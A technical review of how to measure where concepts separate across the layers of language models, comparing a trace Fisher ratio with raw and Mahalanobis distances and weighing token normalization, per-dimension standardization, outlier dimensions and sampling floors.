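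Henry rejects raw centroid distance because the spread of the classes varies between layers. In GPT-2 XL, his main worked example, $S$ for sentiment peaks at layer 24 of 48, and the norm of a typical token grows by 4.5% per layer up to layer 41. If the spread grows at the same rate, it roughly doubles between layers 24 and 41. The raw distance would then be larger at layer 41 than at layer 24 unless $S$ had fallen by more than half, so a plot of raw distance could easily put the peak much too late. He rejects Mahalanobis distance because it requires inverting the covariance matrix, whereas $S$ has a closed form and stays stable with few examples.

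His main finding is that the curves often have several peaks, so reporting only the best layer would miss some of them. He splits the layers at the low points between peaks and calls each segment a concept allocation zone. He counts a peak if it rises above the higher of the two neighbouring low points by at least 0.5% of the curve's maximum, and merges two zones if the valley between them is shallower than 3% of the maximum. On average, a concept has 2.20 zones per model. In Pythia-1.4B, temporal order peaks at layers 4 and 12. In OPT-2.7B, causation peaks at layers 1, 4 and 23.

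A common scale factor can't produce any of these peaks, since it cancels in $S$ at each layer separately. The later peaks also don't simply repeat the earlier ones. In 34 cases with a shallow and a deep peak, Henry compared the directions from one class mean to the other at the two peaks and found an average cosine between 0.12 and 0.41, depending on the concept. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) extends this to 17 concepts in 29 models and finds an average cosine of 0.285 between the directions at the start and the end of a zone, compared with about 0.97 if only sampling noise separated them. $S$ doesn't measure direction, so two layers with the same score may separate the classes along quite different directions.

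The exact number and position of the peaks are less certain. Version 1 reported 3.4 zones per concept, using a dataset labelled as 250 pairs that had about 200. It placed the highest point of the credibility curve in GPT-2 XL at layer 29, with $S = 1.05$. After Henry rebuilt the dataset, the highest point for the same model moved to layer 45, with $S = 1.17$, a shift from 60% to 94% of the model's depth. Peak positions also depend on which model generated the texts. A single language model wrote all the pairs, and when Henry repeated the analysis on four models with pairs from 14 different generators, the peak for a concept moved by a median of 9.4% of the depth.

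Version 1 also claimed that concepts peak in a similar order across models, with a median rank correlation of 0.473. The recomputed figure is 0.05 if each concept is located by the zone with the highest composite score, which combines height, width and the concentration of variance, and 0.43 if it is located by its tallest peak. Henry reports the lower figure as primary, and none of the seven predictions he fixed in advance is confirmed. A ratio score avoids choices about how to prepare the activations, but summarizing the curve requires similar choices.

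The 0.5% threshold is also low compared with the sampling error. If a share $v$ of the within-class variance lies along the class direction, sampling error in that direction gives $S$ a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2v/n}$, where $n$ is the number of independent examples per class. For $v = 1\%$ and $n = 250$, this is 0.009, while the threshold is 0.006 for a maximum of 1.17. The same texts pass through every layer, so the errors at neighbouring layers are largely correlated and the bumps they cause should be smaller than 0.009. Still, the threshold alone can't rule out noise, and the permutation test for the weakest zones covered only 5 of 28 base models.

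### When a few dimensions supply most of the spread

The main objection to $S$ is one that Henry concedes: a few dimensions can supply most of the trace, so equal values of $S$ needn't mean equal separability. To see why, choose coordinates in which the average within-class covariance is diagonal. Let $\sigma_j^2$ be the variance along axis $j$ and $\delta_j$ the difference between the class means there. Then

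$$M^2 = \sum_j \frac{\delta_j^2}{\sigma_j^2}, \qquad S^2 = \sum_j \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}\cdot\frac{\delta_j^2}{\sigma_j^2}.$$

For each axis, both formulas compute the squared class difference divided by the variance. The Mahalanobis distance $M$ adds these values up, while $S$ averages them, weighting each axis by its share of the total variance. An axis with 90% of the variance therefore gets 90% of the weight, even if it is unrelated to the categories.

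Take 100 dimensions, each with variance 1 within the classes, and put a class difference of 2 along one of them. The trace is 100, so

$$S = \frac{2}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.2, \qquad M = 2.$$

Now raise the variance of one unrelated dimension to 901. The trace becomes $99 + 901 = 1{,}000$, and

$$S = \frac{2}{\sqrt{1000}} \approx 0.063, \qquad M = 2.$$

$S$ has dropped by more than two thirds, but with Gaussian classes, the best possible classifier gets 84% right in both cases because it can ignore the noisy dimension.

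If the class difference instead lies along a dimension that holds almost all the variance, $S$ and $M$ are nearly equal, and $S = 0.2$ corresponds to a best accuracy of only 54%. The same score can therefore correspond to a best accuracy of 54% or 84%.

*Emotion2Skill* (2026) computes the trace Fisher ratio at candidate layers of two Qwen3 models and gives a condition under which a higher ratio means better separation. The classes must be Gaussian with the same covariance, and the variance must be equal in every direction. In $d$ dimensions, $M$ is then exactly $\sqrt d\,S$. Since $d$ is the same at every layer of a transformer, the two scores rank the layers identically.

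The variance of real activations differs greatly between directions. *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* (Subedi, Shen and Zhao, 2026) reports that the top eight principal components of BERT-base's activations at the classification token account for 38–46% of the variance. If the variance were equal in all 768 dimensions, eight would account for about 1%.

Even without the condition, $M$ is always at least as large as $S$, because a weighted average can't exceed the sum. A high $S$ therefore guarantees separability, at least for the true means and covariances. *Hallucination Basins* claims that high values of its ratio, which equals $S^2/2$, indicate linearly separable classes. With Gaussian classes of equal covariance, a value above about 5.4 does guarantee 95% accuracy.

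A low $S$ does not mean that the classes are hard to separate. In the first version of the example above, $S^2/2$ is only 0.02, but the best accuracy is 84%. Zhang and Rayz found that one of their two models, the one specialized for code, separated the "harder" and "easier" instructions less clearly than the other. That may mean only that its activations vary more in unrelated directions. The two classes differ in an instruction the model has just processed, so a trained classifier could probably tell them apart easily in both models. It is also unclear from their formula whether the sum over dimensions comes before or after the division. If it comes after, each dimension counts equally and the score is no longer a raw one.

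An unrelated dimension can create peaks as well as lower the whole curve. Suppose the class difference and the rest of the spread stay constant through the network, but one noisy dimension grows in the early layers and shrinks before the end. $S$ then dips in the middle, leaving a peak on either side. A 6.3% rise in the trace is enough to create a 3% valley, since $1/0.97^2 \approx 1.063$, and Henry's method separates two zones at that depth.

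This probably doesn't explain most of his results. A noisy dimension of this kind should affect all concepts in a model similarly, but in GPT-2 XL the main peaks range from layer 13 for negation to layer 45 for credibility. He also takes activations at the final token, which avoids the massive activations at the first. But the seven datasets contain different texts, so their spreads may change differently across layers, and a small dip in one curve could still come from the denominator.

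The "coherence" measure in Henry's paper would help to check this. It is the share of the variance, over both classes together, that lies along the first principal component. In the example, it rises from 2% to 90% when the noisy dimension appears, so a dip in $S$ at a layer where coherence jumps is suspect. The composite score for zones instead uses coherence as a bonus that raises a peak's score, although Henry notes that the first component may reflect spread within the classes. Some peaks may therefore score higher because of variation unrelated to the concept.

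In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a case in which the direction of the spread matters a great deal. They trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older recurrent design, on the same 10 billion tokens, then tried to read the last digit of a number from its embedding with a linear probe. The class means varied more in the LSTM, but the probe stayed at chance on the LSTM's embeddings and scored 85 on the transformer's, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Along the best single direction, the ratio of between-class to within-class variance was about 100 times smaller in the LSTM.

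Their explanation is that the LSTM's within-class variance is very uneven and obscures the class differences. Because they compare unnormalized variation between means, the result is direct evidence against raw centroid distance. In their constructed example, the class differences stay fixed while the within-class spread grows, so $S$ would fall, as it should. The narrower objection to $S$ is that it penalizes variance equally whether or not that variance obscures the class difference.

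### What $S$ shows when the classes are identical

Sampling error keeps $S$ above zero even for two groups with no true difference. With $n$ independent examples per class, the expected squared distance between the estimated means is $2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/n$, so

$$S \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/n}{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}} = \sqrt{\frac2n}.$$

For $n = 250$ this floor is 0.09. Because the trace cancels, the floor doesn't depend on the scale or number of dimensions, so it is the same at every layer, unlike the floor for raw centroid distance.

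A constant floor still distorts the curve's shape, because the measured $S^2$ is on average roughly the true $S^2$ plus $2/n$. In the example, the true values of 0.2 and 0.063 would appear as about 0.22 and 0.11, so a fall of two thirds would look like a fall of one half. Subtracting $2/n$ from $S^2$ corrects this on average. At $S = 1.17$ the correction is only 0.3%, so Henry's highest peaks hardly change, but the flat, low stretches of a curve may be mostly floor.

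The same floor applies to the other versions of the score, in different units. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti, 2026) uses one of them, $V$, for image models. $V$ is the summed variance of the two classes divided by the squared distance between their means, so it falls as separation improves.

| Score | In terms of $S$ | Example, all variances 1 | Example, one variance 901 | Identical classes, $n = 250$ |
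|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry | $S$ | 0.2 | 0.063 | 0.09 |
| *Hallucination Basins* | $S^2/2$ | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| *Emotion2Skill*, for two equal classes | $S^2/4$ | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Luthra and colleagues | $2/S^2$ | 50 | 500 | 250 |

When one variance is 901, the true separation is below the floor in every row, even though a good classifier would be right 84% of the time.

The floor depends strongly on the number of examples. For $C$ classes and $N$ examples in total, the trace Fisher ratio of identical classes is about $(C-1)/(N-C)$. With two classes, the ratio is about 0.071 for 16 examples and 0.004 for 256. Layer curves from different papers are therefore hard to compare at low values unless the papers used the same number of examples.

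The floor can be less constant than the formula suggests, because Henry's examples come in matched pairs and aren't fully independent. If the two members of a pair share a topic and their activations correlate at 0.5, the shared part cancels in the difference of means and the floor falls from 0.09 to 0.063. That correlation may well change with depth, and the floor would change with it.

Outlier dimensions also make individual measurements vary more around the floor. With 100 equal variances and identical Gaussian classes, $S$ exceeds 0.10 in about one sample in twenty. With one variance at 901, it exceeds 0.17 equally often. Almost all of the scatter then comes from a single coordinate, so averaging over dimensions does little to reduce it.

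### Where the whole spread does matter

A defender of $S$ can reply that the trace is the right denominator for anyone who works with distances in the raw stream. Clustering, nearest-neighbour search and classification by the nearest class mean all use Euclidean distance, so a dimension with enormous variance makes them work less well. When such a dimension lowers $S$, the lower score correctly reflects this effect.

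This is largely right for nearest-neighbour search. The squared distance between two activations averages $2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ if they come from the same class and $2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma + D^2$ if they come from different classes, so the relative difference is $D^2/(2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma) = S^2/2$. In the example, the average squared distance is 2% larger between classes than within a class before the noisy dimension appears, and 0.2% larger afterwards.

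Luthra and colleagues show that when the class means are known exactly, a nearest-mean classifier's error depends only on the variance along the line between them. The rest of the trace affects the error only when the means are estimated from examples, and its effect shrinks as the number of examples grows.

This may take a very large number of examples. In the example, a classifier with exact means gets 84% right with or without the noisy dimension. If it estimates the means from 250 examples per class, it gets about 82% without the noisy dimension and about 53% with it. The errors in the means are largest along the noisy dimension and tilt the classifier towards it. Reducing the effect of this tilt to the size of the ordinary variation along the class direction would take around 400,000 examples per class. So at $n = 250$ the fall in $S$ correctly predicts lower accuracy for this classifier.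 A linear discriminant that also estimates the covariance from the same 500 examples would get about 79% with or without the noisy dimension.

*On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) gives the reply some theoretical support with an upper bound on the nearest-mean classifier's error in terms of $V$. If $V$ is small, and $S$ therefore large, the error must be small. In language models, $V$ is often too large for the bound to help. In the simple form that Luthra and colleagues quote, the error for two classes is at most roughly $V$. Even at $S = 1.17$, $V$ is 1.46, which is uninformative as a bound because an error rate can't exceed 1.

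Their experiments also show that the trace can fail to reflect a large improvement. As they trained image encoders without labels, the variance along the line between class means, divided by the squared distance between the means, fell from 0.5–2 to 0.03–0.125. $V$ fell only modestly, and sometimes rose for a while, so a curve of $S$ over training would not have shown most of the change. They measured this over training time, not across layers, but the same divergence could occur between two layers of a language model.

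The reply is weakest when the question is what the model itself can use. Attention and MLP sublayers apply learned weights to the stream, which can give a noisy dimension almost no influence. For example, Gong and colleagues studied a transformer for tabular data whose class margins widen mostly near the output, but classifiers fitted separately to each layer already reach 82.2% accuracy at layer 2, averaged over 72 tasks, and only 85.6% at the last layer.

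## The case for normalizing each token as the model does

The sublayers of a pre-norm model work only on normalized copies of the residual stream, so the raw stream may be the wrong place to measure what the model itself can use. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, point out that one could train probes on these copies instead. On this view, a layer curve should compare the categories in the normalized copies.

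Normalizing each token also removes differences in scale between individual activations, which a ratio score keeps. The choice matters little in a post-norm model such as BERT, whose residual stream is already normalized.

### What a linear probe can absorb

LayerNorm's four operations are subtracting the mean coordinate (centering), dividing by the standard deviation, multiplying by the gain $\gamma$ and adding the shift $\beta$. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) describes the first two geometrically. Centering removes the component of $h$ along the all-ones vector $\mathbf 1$, and the division gives what is left a length of exactly $\sqrt d$. Altogether,

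$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{P h}{\sigma(h)} + \beta, \qquad P = I - \tfrac1d\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top .$$

Only $\sigma(h)$ varies between tokens, while $P$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ stay the same. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, explain that one can therefore fold the centering, gain and shift into the weights of neighbouring layers without changing what the model computes. The division can't be folded in, because a fixed matrix can't divide each token by a different number.

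A linear probe can do the same folding. Suppose a probe with weights $w$ and offset $b$ reads the normalized activations. Its output is

$$w\cdot\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h) + b = \frac{v\cdot h}{\sigma(h)} + t, \qquad v = P(\gamma\odot w), \quad t = w\cdot\beta + b .$$

Since $\sigma(h)$ is positive, multiplying by it doesn't change the sign, so the probe on normalized activations predicts the class from the sign of $v\cdot h + t\,\sigma(h)$. A probe on the raw activations uses the sign of $v\cdot h + t$, so it compares $v\cdot h$ with a fixed threshold, while the normalized probe's threshold grows with the size of the token's activation. With $t = -5$, for example, two tokens that both have $v\cdot h = 8$ are on the same side for the raw probe, but on opposite sides for the normalized probe if one has $\sigma = 1$ and the other $\sigma = 2$.

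When $t = 0$, the boundary passes through the origin and both probes make identical predictions. They can also match each other's predictions when all tokens at the layer have the same $\sigma$, because adjusting the offset can compensate for a constant $\sigma$.

Centering removes the average coordinate, which a raw probe can use, but this loss is probably small. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) reports that models' hidden states are naturally orthogonal to the all-ones vector at inference time, which makes centering redundant in practice. If the probe's weights are penalized, the gain also affects the comparison somewhat, because it changes the penalty for using each dimension.

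### The comparison on GPT-2

Vigneaux and colleagues tested how much the division matters using structural probes, which recover a sentence's grammar as a tree linking each word to the word it depends on. A structural probe is a matrix $B$, here with 64 rows, fitted so that $\lVert B(x_i - x_j)\rVert^2$ approximates the number of links between words $i$ and $j$ in the tree. The predicted tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the projected words, and the score is the share of true links it contains.

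The shift $\beta$ cancels in the difference $x_i - x_j$, and $B$ can absorb the gain and the centering. Comparing raw with layer-normalized activations therefore isolates the effect of dividing by each token's own standard deviation. The comparison used 12-layer GPT-2, with activations taken at 26 points along the residual stream.

The best probe on raw activations scored 0.7755, at checkpoint 16, and the best on normalized activations scored 0.7741, at checkpoint 15. The difference is about 47 links out of 33,686. Averaged over all checkpoints, the normalized version scored 0.0050 lower, and the gap exceeded 0.015 only at the deepest checkpoints, where the norms of the raw activations grow sharply. The layers chosen using the two sets of scores would be within one sublayer of each other.

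Even the larger gap at the end may not come from differences between tokens. The probes had the same learning rate at every checkpoint, and their optimizer, Adam, changes each weight by roughly the same amount per step regardless of gradient size. If the activations are ten times as long, the same step moves the projected words ten times as far, so a scale factor common to all tokens could affect the raw probe's training at the deepest checkpoints. Dividing all raw activations at a checkpoint by one constant would remove that effect and leave only the differences between tokens. The study trained only one probe per checkpoint, so it doesn't measure how much scores vary between training runs, and a mean difference of 0.0050 may be within that variation.

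The result covers one small model and one kind of probe. Ratio scores have no trained matrix to absorb the gain or the centering, so they may be more sensitive than the probe to the choice of normalization.

### Which normalization

"Layer-normalized" can mean several things. Unit-length scaling divides $h$ by $\lVert h\rVert$. RMSNorm without its gain divides $h$ by $\lVert h\rVert/\sqrt d$, so every vector has length $\sqrt d$ instead of 1. Since $d$ is the same at every layer of a model, this factor cancels in a ratio score and only stretches a curve of raw centroid distance vertically. LayerNorm without its gain and shift is the same as RMSNorm, except that it first subtracts the mean of each vector's entries. For most language models, the three should give nearly the same curve, up to that factor of $\sqrt d$.

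The gain can make a much larger difference. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) shows that it stretches the sphere on which the normalized vectors would otherwise lie into an ellipsoid, so some dimensions affect distances more than others. In the earlier example with 100 dimensions, one unrelated dimension with variance 901 lowered $S$ from 0.2 to 0.063. If the next sublayer's gain is 0.1 on that dimension and 1 on the others, its variance shrinks to 9.01. Leaving the division aside, the trace becomes 108 and $S$ recovers to $2/\sqrt{108} \approx 0.19$. Including the gain would make the score reflect that little of the noisy dimension's variance reaches the sublayer.

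However, the gain is partly a matter of bookkeeping. If a sublayer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix $W$, then

$$W(\gamma\odot x) = \left(W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\right)x ,$$

so one can set every gain to 1 and rescale the columns of $W$ instead. TransformerLens, an interpretability library by Nanda and Bloom, has an option that does this. The model gives the same outputs as before, but $S$ in the example drops back from 0.19 to 0.063. A score that includes the gain therefore depends on how someone has stored the weights.

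Applying the gain can also bring back a trend in scale. The gains before LLaMA-2 7B's MLPs increase with depth, so a raw centroid distance computed with them would tend to rise with depth even if nothing else changed. Leaving the gain out seems the safer default for comparing layers.

Leaving out the gain and shift also avoids having to choose between the model's normalizations. Attention, the MLP and the final output each have their own gain and shift, but they all divide a given $h$ by the same $\sigma(h)$. If a gain is included, the right choice depends on what is being measured. The next sublayer's gain is appropriate for measuring separation in that sublayer's input. The final gain makes layers easier to compare because it weights the dimensions identically at every layer, but that weighting is suited to the model's output.

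### Distances between normalized vectors

With unit-length vectors, distances depend only on angles. Let $p$ be the average cosine between activations of the same class (counting each activation's cosine of 1 with itself) and $q$ the average cosine between activations of different classes. The squared length of a class mean is the average cosine within that class, and the class's spread is 1 minus that squared length. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* uses the same identity for a whole layer. For two classes of equal size, it gives

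$$D^2 = 2(p-q), \qquad S^2 = \frac{2(p-q)}{1-p}.$$

After token normalization, the raw centroid distance $D$ can't exceed 2 and no longer grows with the length of the vectors. It can still mislead, because it shrinks when later layers add the same vector to every activation. For example, if $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0$, then $D = 1$ and $S = 1.41$. Adding a shared vector seven times as long as the unit vectors, and at right angles to all of them, then normalizing again, raises the cosines to $p = 0.99$ and $q = 0.98$. $D$ falls to 0.14, even though adding the shared vector doesn't change the differences between activations, while $S$ stays at 1.41. The distance therefore still needs to be divided by the spread after token normalization.

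### Averaging before or after normalizing

Many studies represent a passage by the average of its tokens' activations. The average depends heavily on whether one normalizes before or after taking it. Suppose a passage has ten tokens and $u$ and $v$ are unit vectors at right angles. One token has norm 1,000 and points along $u$. The other nine have norm 10 and point along $v$. Averaging the raw vectors gives

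$$\frac{1000\,u + 9\cdot 10\,v}{10} = 100\,u + 9\,v ,$$

while scaling each token to unit length first gives

$$\frac{u + 9\,v}{10} = 0.1\,u + 0.9\,v .$$

Normalizing the raw average afterwards doesn't fix this. The result is about $0.996\,u + 0.090\,v$, in which the nine tokens account for less than 1% of the squared length. If those tokens express the review's sentiment, any variation in the tenth will make the difference between positive and negative reviews hard to see. Vector lengths this uneven do occur, especially where massive activations inflate the first token. Baroni and colleagues found that the first position and end-of-text tokens consistently have higher variance than other tokens in GPT-2 models.

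The model normalizes each token before an attention head computes a vector from it, and the head then takes a weighted average of these vectors. If a head attended equally to all ten tokens, it would compute a linear function of $0.1\,u + 0.9\,v$, so this average is better for studying what information the model could get from the passage.

The average of a set of unit vectors is longer when the tokens point in more similar directions. The average above has length 0.91, while the average of ten tokens at right angles to one another would have length 0.32. Normalizing the average as well would remove this difference, which makes sense only if the similarity of the tokens' directions has no bearing on the categories.

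### When length is the only difference

Suppose every activation in class A has norm 50, every activation in class B has norm 100, and all of them point in the same direction. Before normalization, a norm threshold of 75 separates the classes perfectly. After normalization, all the activations are identical, so no score can separate the classes.

The next sublayer can't tell them apart either. It receives the same input for both classes and returns the same output $f$. But the model then adds $f$ to vectors of different lengths. If $f$ has length 10 and is at right angles to the stream, it turns the vector by

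$$\arctan\frac{10}{50} \approx 11.3^\circ \ \text{ in class A}, \qquad \arctan\frac{10}{100} \approx 5.7^\circ \ \text{ in class B}.$$

The classes now point in different directions, so the next sublayer can distinguish them. A curve computed on normalized activations would be zero before the addition and positive after it, even though the sublayer computed nothing about the category. The curve would correctly show when the model can read the difference, but it would mislead someone looking for when the information first enters the stream, because the information was already there as a difference in length.

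How often this matters depends on how much norms vary within a layer, and two measurements of that variation differ widely. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* measured a standard deviation of only 2–4% of the mean, which it takes as evidence that activations differ almost entirely in direction. It relates this low variation to a property of high-dimensional vectors. If the coordinates are independent and roughly normal, the norm's standard deviation is about $1/\sqrt{2d}$ of its mean, or 1.1% for $d = 4{,}096$. The measured variation is about two to three times that.

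*Scaling Adaptive Depth* finds far more variation, even among vectors that point in similar directions. It grouped the activations at each layer of its own pre-norm models into 32,000 clusters by direction, and divided each norm by its cluster's average. The 10th percentile of these ratios averaged between 0.72 and 0.81, and the 90th between 1.21 and 1.30. If the norms are roughly normally distributed, this implies a standard deviation of about 16–23% of the cluster average. The same update would turn a vector at the 10th percentile 1.5 to 1.8 times as far as one at the 90th.

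The prompts probably account for much of the disagreement. The lower figure comes from the last token of 40 prompts, taken from a set that rewords 14 questions in 16 ways each. The prompts printed in the paper from this set all end with "Final answer:", so the study largely compares the same token in similar contexts. The models also differ, since the second study used research models with 900 million parameters. Last tokens from a fixed template are probably closer to the 2–4% case. Dividing by each token's norm is then almost the same as dividing by the layer's average, which leaves a ratio score unchanged. For tokens from varied positions and texts, the larger figure is the better guide.

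Norms that vary by only 3% can still carry information about the class. If every activation in one class had norm 97 and every activation in the other had norm 103, the standard deviation would be 3% of the mean, and the norm alone would separate the classes perfectly. Comparing the norms of the two classes directly is a simple way to check whether normalizing would discard a difference.

### What the model does with length

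Interventions on the stream suggest that direction matters more than length, but length also matters. In ten instruction-tuned models, *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification* set aside a few directions linked to the next prediction and altered the remaining component, which spans over 99% of the dimensions. Scrambling this component's direction while keeping its length constant changed the next-token probabilities by 2.8 nats on average (measured by KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions). Halving its length changed them by 0.047 nats.

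That sixty-fold gap exaggerates the contrast, because scrambling a vector moves it by about 1.4 times its length, while halving moves it by half its length. In a separate test of generated text, halving the component once still changed 61% of the continuations. Some of those changes may also come from a change in direction, since shrinking one component turns the whole vector slightly towards its other components.

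In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) moved every token's vector in Pythia-410M by a fixed distance at each of layers 8 to 15, either by changing its length or by turning it in a random direction. Norms at these layers are typically 15 to 25. A move of 1 raised the prediction loss by 0.368 when it turned the vector and by 0.009 when it changed the length. For a move of 5, the increases were 3.757 and 0.700. The damage from changing the length must come from the altered balance between the existing stream and what later sublayers add to it.

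The order reversed on a grammar test, where changing the vector's length did more harm than turning it. The test has 200 pairs of sentences, and the verb agrees with its subject in only one sentence of each pair. The model originally gave the correct sentence the higher probability in 89.5% of the pairs. A move of 5 lowered this to 69.1% when it changed the length, but only to 87.9% when it turned the vector. Vardhan and Teja conclude that length plays its own role in fine-grained syntactic judgments, though they found different patterns in models with RMSNorm.

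The grammar result is hard to interpret. Rotating the vectors nearly doubled the prediction loss, from 4.1 to 7.9, but barely changed the grammar score. The procedure also chose at random whether to lengthen or shorten a vector. If that choice differed between the two sentences of a pair, it could have shifted their probabilities by different amounts for reasons unrelated to grammar. The loss figures are easier to trust and show a modest but real effect of length.

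Some neurons seem to use the residual stream's norm to adjust the model's confidence. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) identified "entropy neurons", which greatly increase the divisor in the final LayerNorm while hardly changing how the model ranks possible next words. This generally makes the model less confident, although raising such a neuron's activation sometimes had the opposite effect. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) explains that entropy neurons write almost exclusively to a subspace of about a dozen of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. This subspace has almost no effect on the output of the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for each word.

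For example, suppose the part of the stream that affects the output has length 100, and an entropy neuron adds a component of length 173 that the unembedding maps to zero. This doubles the total length to 200, so the normalization halves the part that affects the output. A gap of 2 between two words' scores shrinks to 1, and the odds in favour of the first word fall from about 7.4 to 2.7.

Token normalization preserves the effect of these neurons, so they are not a reason to keep the norm. The normalized vector points further into the ignored directions, and its other components are smaller. This effect depends on adding length in particular directions. Doubling the length of the whole vector just before the final normalization would leave the output unchanged.

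Two studies suggest that models can do without most other differences in length between tokens. In one, Baroni and colleagues replaced the division by $\sigma(h)$ with division by a fixed average, one normalization at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each step. For GPT-2 XL, the loss on held-out web text was only 0.025 higher than that of a model fine-tuned for the same number of steps with its normalization intact. The original model does use the division, since replacing all of it at once broke the model beyond repair. The fine-tuning also rewarded the model for giving its tokens similar standard deviations. The altered model became extremely overconfident on a few unusual texts, as one might expect after removing the mechanism that entropy neurons rely on.

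*Scaling Adaptive Depth* goes further with an architecture that scales each update to the token's current length, so that it turns short and long vectors equally far. At all five depths tested, models of this design reached a lower training loss than ordinary pre-norm models with the same number of parameters. The design changes other things too, so the improvement may have other causes. It treats length as a nuisance for the sublayers but keeps the accumulated length as a separate number, which controls the confidence of the final prediction.

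Token normalization has a drawback when a few dimensions vary enormously, because every coordinate is divided by the same number, $\sigma(h)$. Suppose a noisy coordinate is 0 in some examples and 40 in others, and the rest of the vector has length 30. The total length is then 30 or 50, so after scaling to unit length, the rest of the vector has length 1 or 0.6. A probe on the raw activations could exclude the noise by giving that coordinate zero weight. For a probe on the normalized activations, zero weight isn't enough. Its threshold in raw units is $t\,\sigma(h)$, which still varies with the noise unless the boundary passes through the origin. The model's own sublayers are subject to the same interference. Normalization also leaves the noisy coordinate much larger than the others, so it can still distort a ratio score.

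## The case for standardizing each dimension at each layer

Per-layer standardization shrinks a noisy coordinate directly. For each dimension $j$ at a layer, it subtracts the mean $\mu_j$ and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma_j$, both computed over the examples at that layer:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{h_{ij} - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

Standardizing gives every dimension mean 0 and variance 1 at each layer. This removes any scale factor common to all dimensions and keeps a dimension from outweighing the others just because its variance is larger. Supporters argue that without standardization, a few outlier dimensions determine most distances and cosines, especially in late layers. A trend across layers could then come from those few dimensions.

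### Outlier dimensions and the apparent decline in late layers

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) reported that the average cosine between two random words in GPT-2 is about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, and then rises until the vectors of almost any two words in the last layer point the same way. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced such high cosines to a few outlier dimensions. A cosine is a sum with one term, $u_j v_j/(\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)$, for each dimension $j$, so they averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia to see how much each dimension contributed, in four models with 12 layers and 768 dimensions.

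| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the largest dimension | Share from the largest three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 97% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 89% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 95% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

In XLNet's layer 10, one dimension contributes 99.0% of the average cosine. In its last layer, the largest coordinate has a mean of 180, while the others average −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five dimensions that contributed most, the average cosine was at most 0.25 at every layer of every model they tested.

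A coordinate with a large but constant value would raise all cosines without changing which pairs are most similar. One way to check for this is to correlate the cosines before and after removing the largest dimensions. In BERT's layer 11, the cosines computed without one dimension explained only 4.6% of the variance in the original ones. In XLNet's layer 12, the figure was 2.8%. In GPT-2's last layer, it was 82% after removing one dimension, but only 23% after removing three.

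The most important result for layer curves comes from Timkey and van Schijndel, who compared cosines between words with human similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs. They averaged each word's activations over 200 to 500 sentences and measured agreement by rank correlation. On raw activations, the agreement drops in the final layers, and earlier work had concluded that these layers encode less general word meaning and more information specific to the training task. After standardization, the later layers agree with the ratings as well as the middle layers do, or better. Standardization improved the agreement at nearly every layer of all four models, except for BERT's early layers. Most of the apparent decline therefore came from the way cosines weight the dimensions.

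They also tested whether the models' predictions depend on these dimensions by setting one dimension at a time to zero in the last four layers. The dimensions with the most influence on cosines weren't the ones with the most influence on predictions. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dominant dimensions hardly changed the predictions. The values of these dimensions mostly depend on whether a token is a full stop or comes first in the text.

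The outlier dimensions do carry some information, though. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) finds that last-layer outlier dimensions in many modern language models help predict frequent words, and that the other dimensions can together outweigh them when the context calls for a rarer word. Standardization keeps this information and only reduces its weight. That is reasonable for a score that compares true and false statements, but less so if the categories differ partly in word frequency.

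### How far this applies to distances and to newer models

The evidence on cosines only partly applies to ratio scores. In most of the four models, Timkey and van Schijndel got substantial gains from subtracting the mean alone. A shared offset doesn't affect a ratio score on raw activations, so centering wouldn't improve it. But centering wasn't enough in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet because one to three dimensions have such high variance there, and unequal variance does affect ratio scores.

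They repeated the removal test with Euclidean distance, ranking the dimensions by variance. The published figures for RoBERTa and XLNet are identical to the cosine figures at every layer, which looks like a copying error, so only GPT-2 and BERT provide separate evidence. In BERT, at least 92% of the variance in the distances remains after the top-ranked dimensions are removed in layers 1 to 9. The share falls to 43% at layer 11 and returns to 99% at layer 12. In GPT-2, removing three dimensions leaves 78% at layer 2, 0.2% at layer 9 and 97% at layer 11. The influence of outlier dimensions can change abruptly between neighbouring layers, which could create peaks and dips in a raw curve.

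The GPT-2 result may depend heavily on the first token. Removing the single dimension with the highest variance leaves 99% at layer 9, so the next two dimensions must carry almost the same information. Since the outlier dimensions respond strongly to position 0, that information is probably whether a pair includes the first token. With inputs of 128 tokens, only about 1.6% of random pairs do, but a massive activation there could still account for most of the variance in distance. Recording only the last token of each text might give much weaker outliers.

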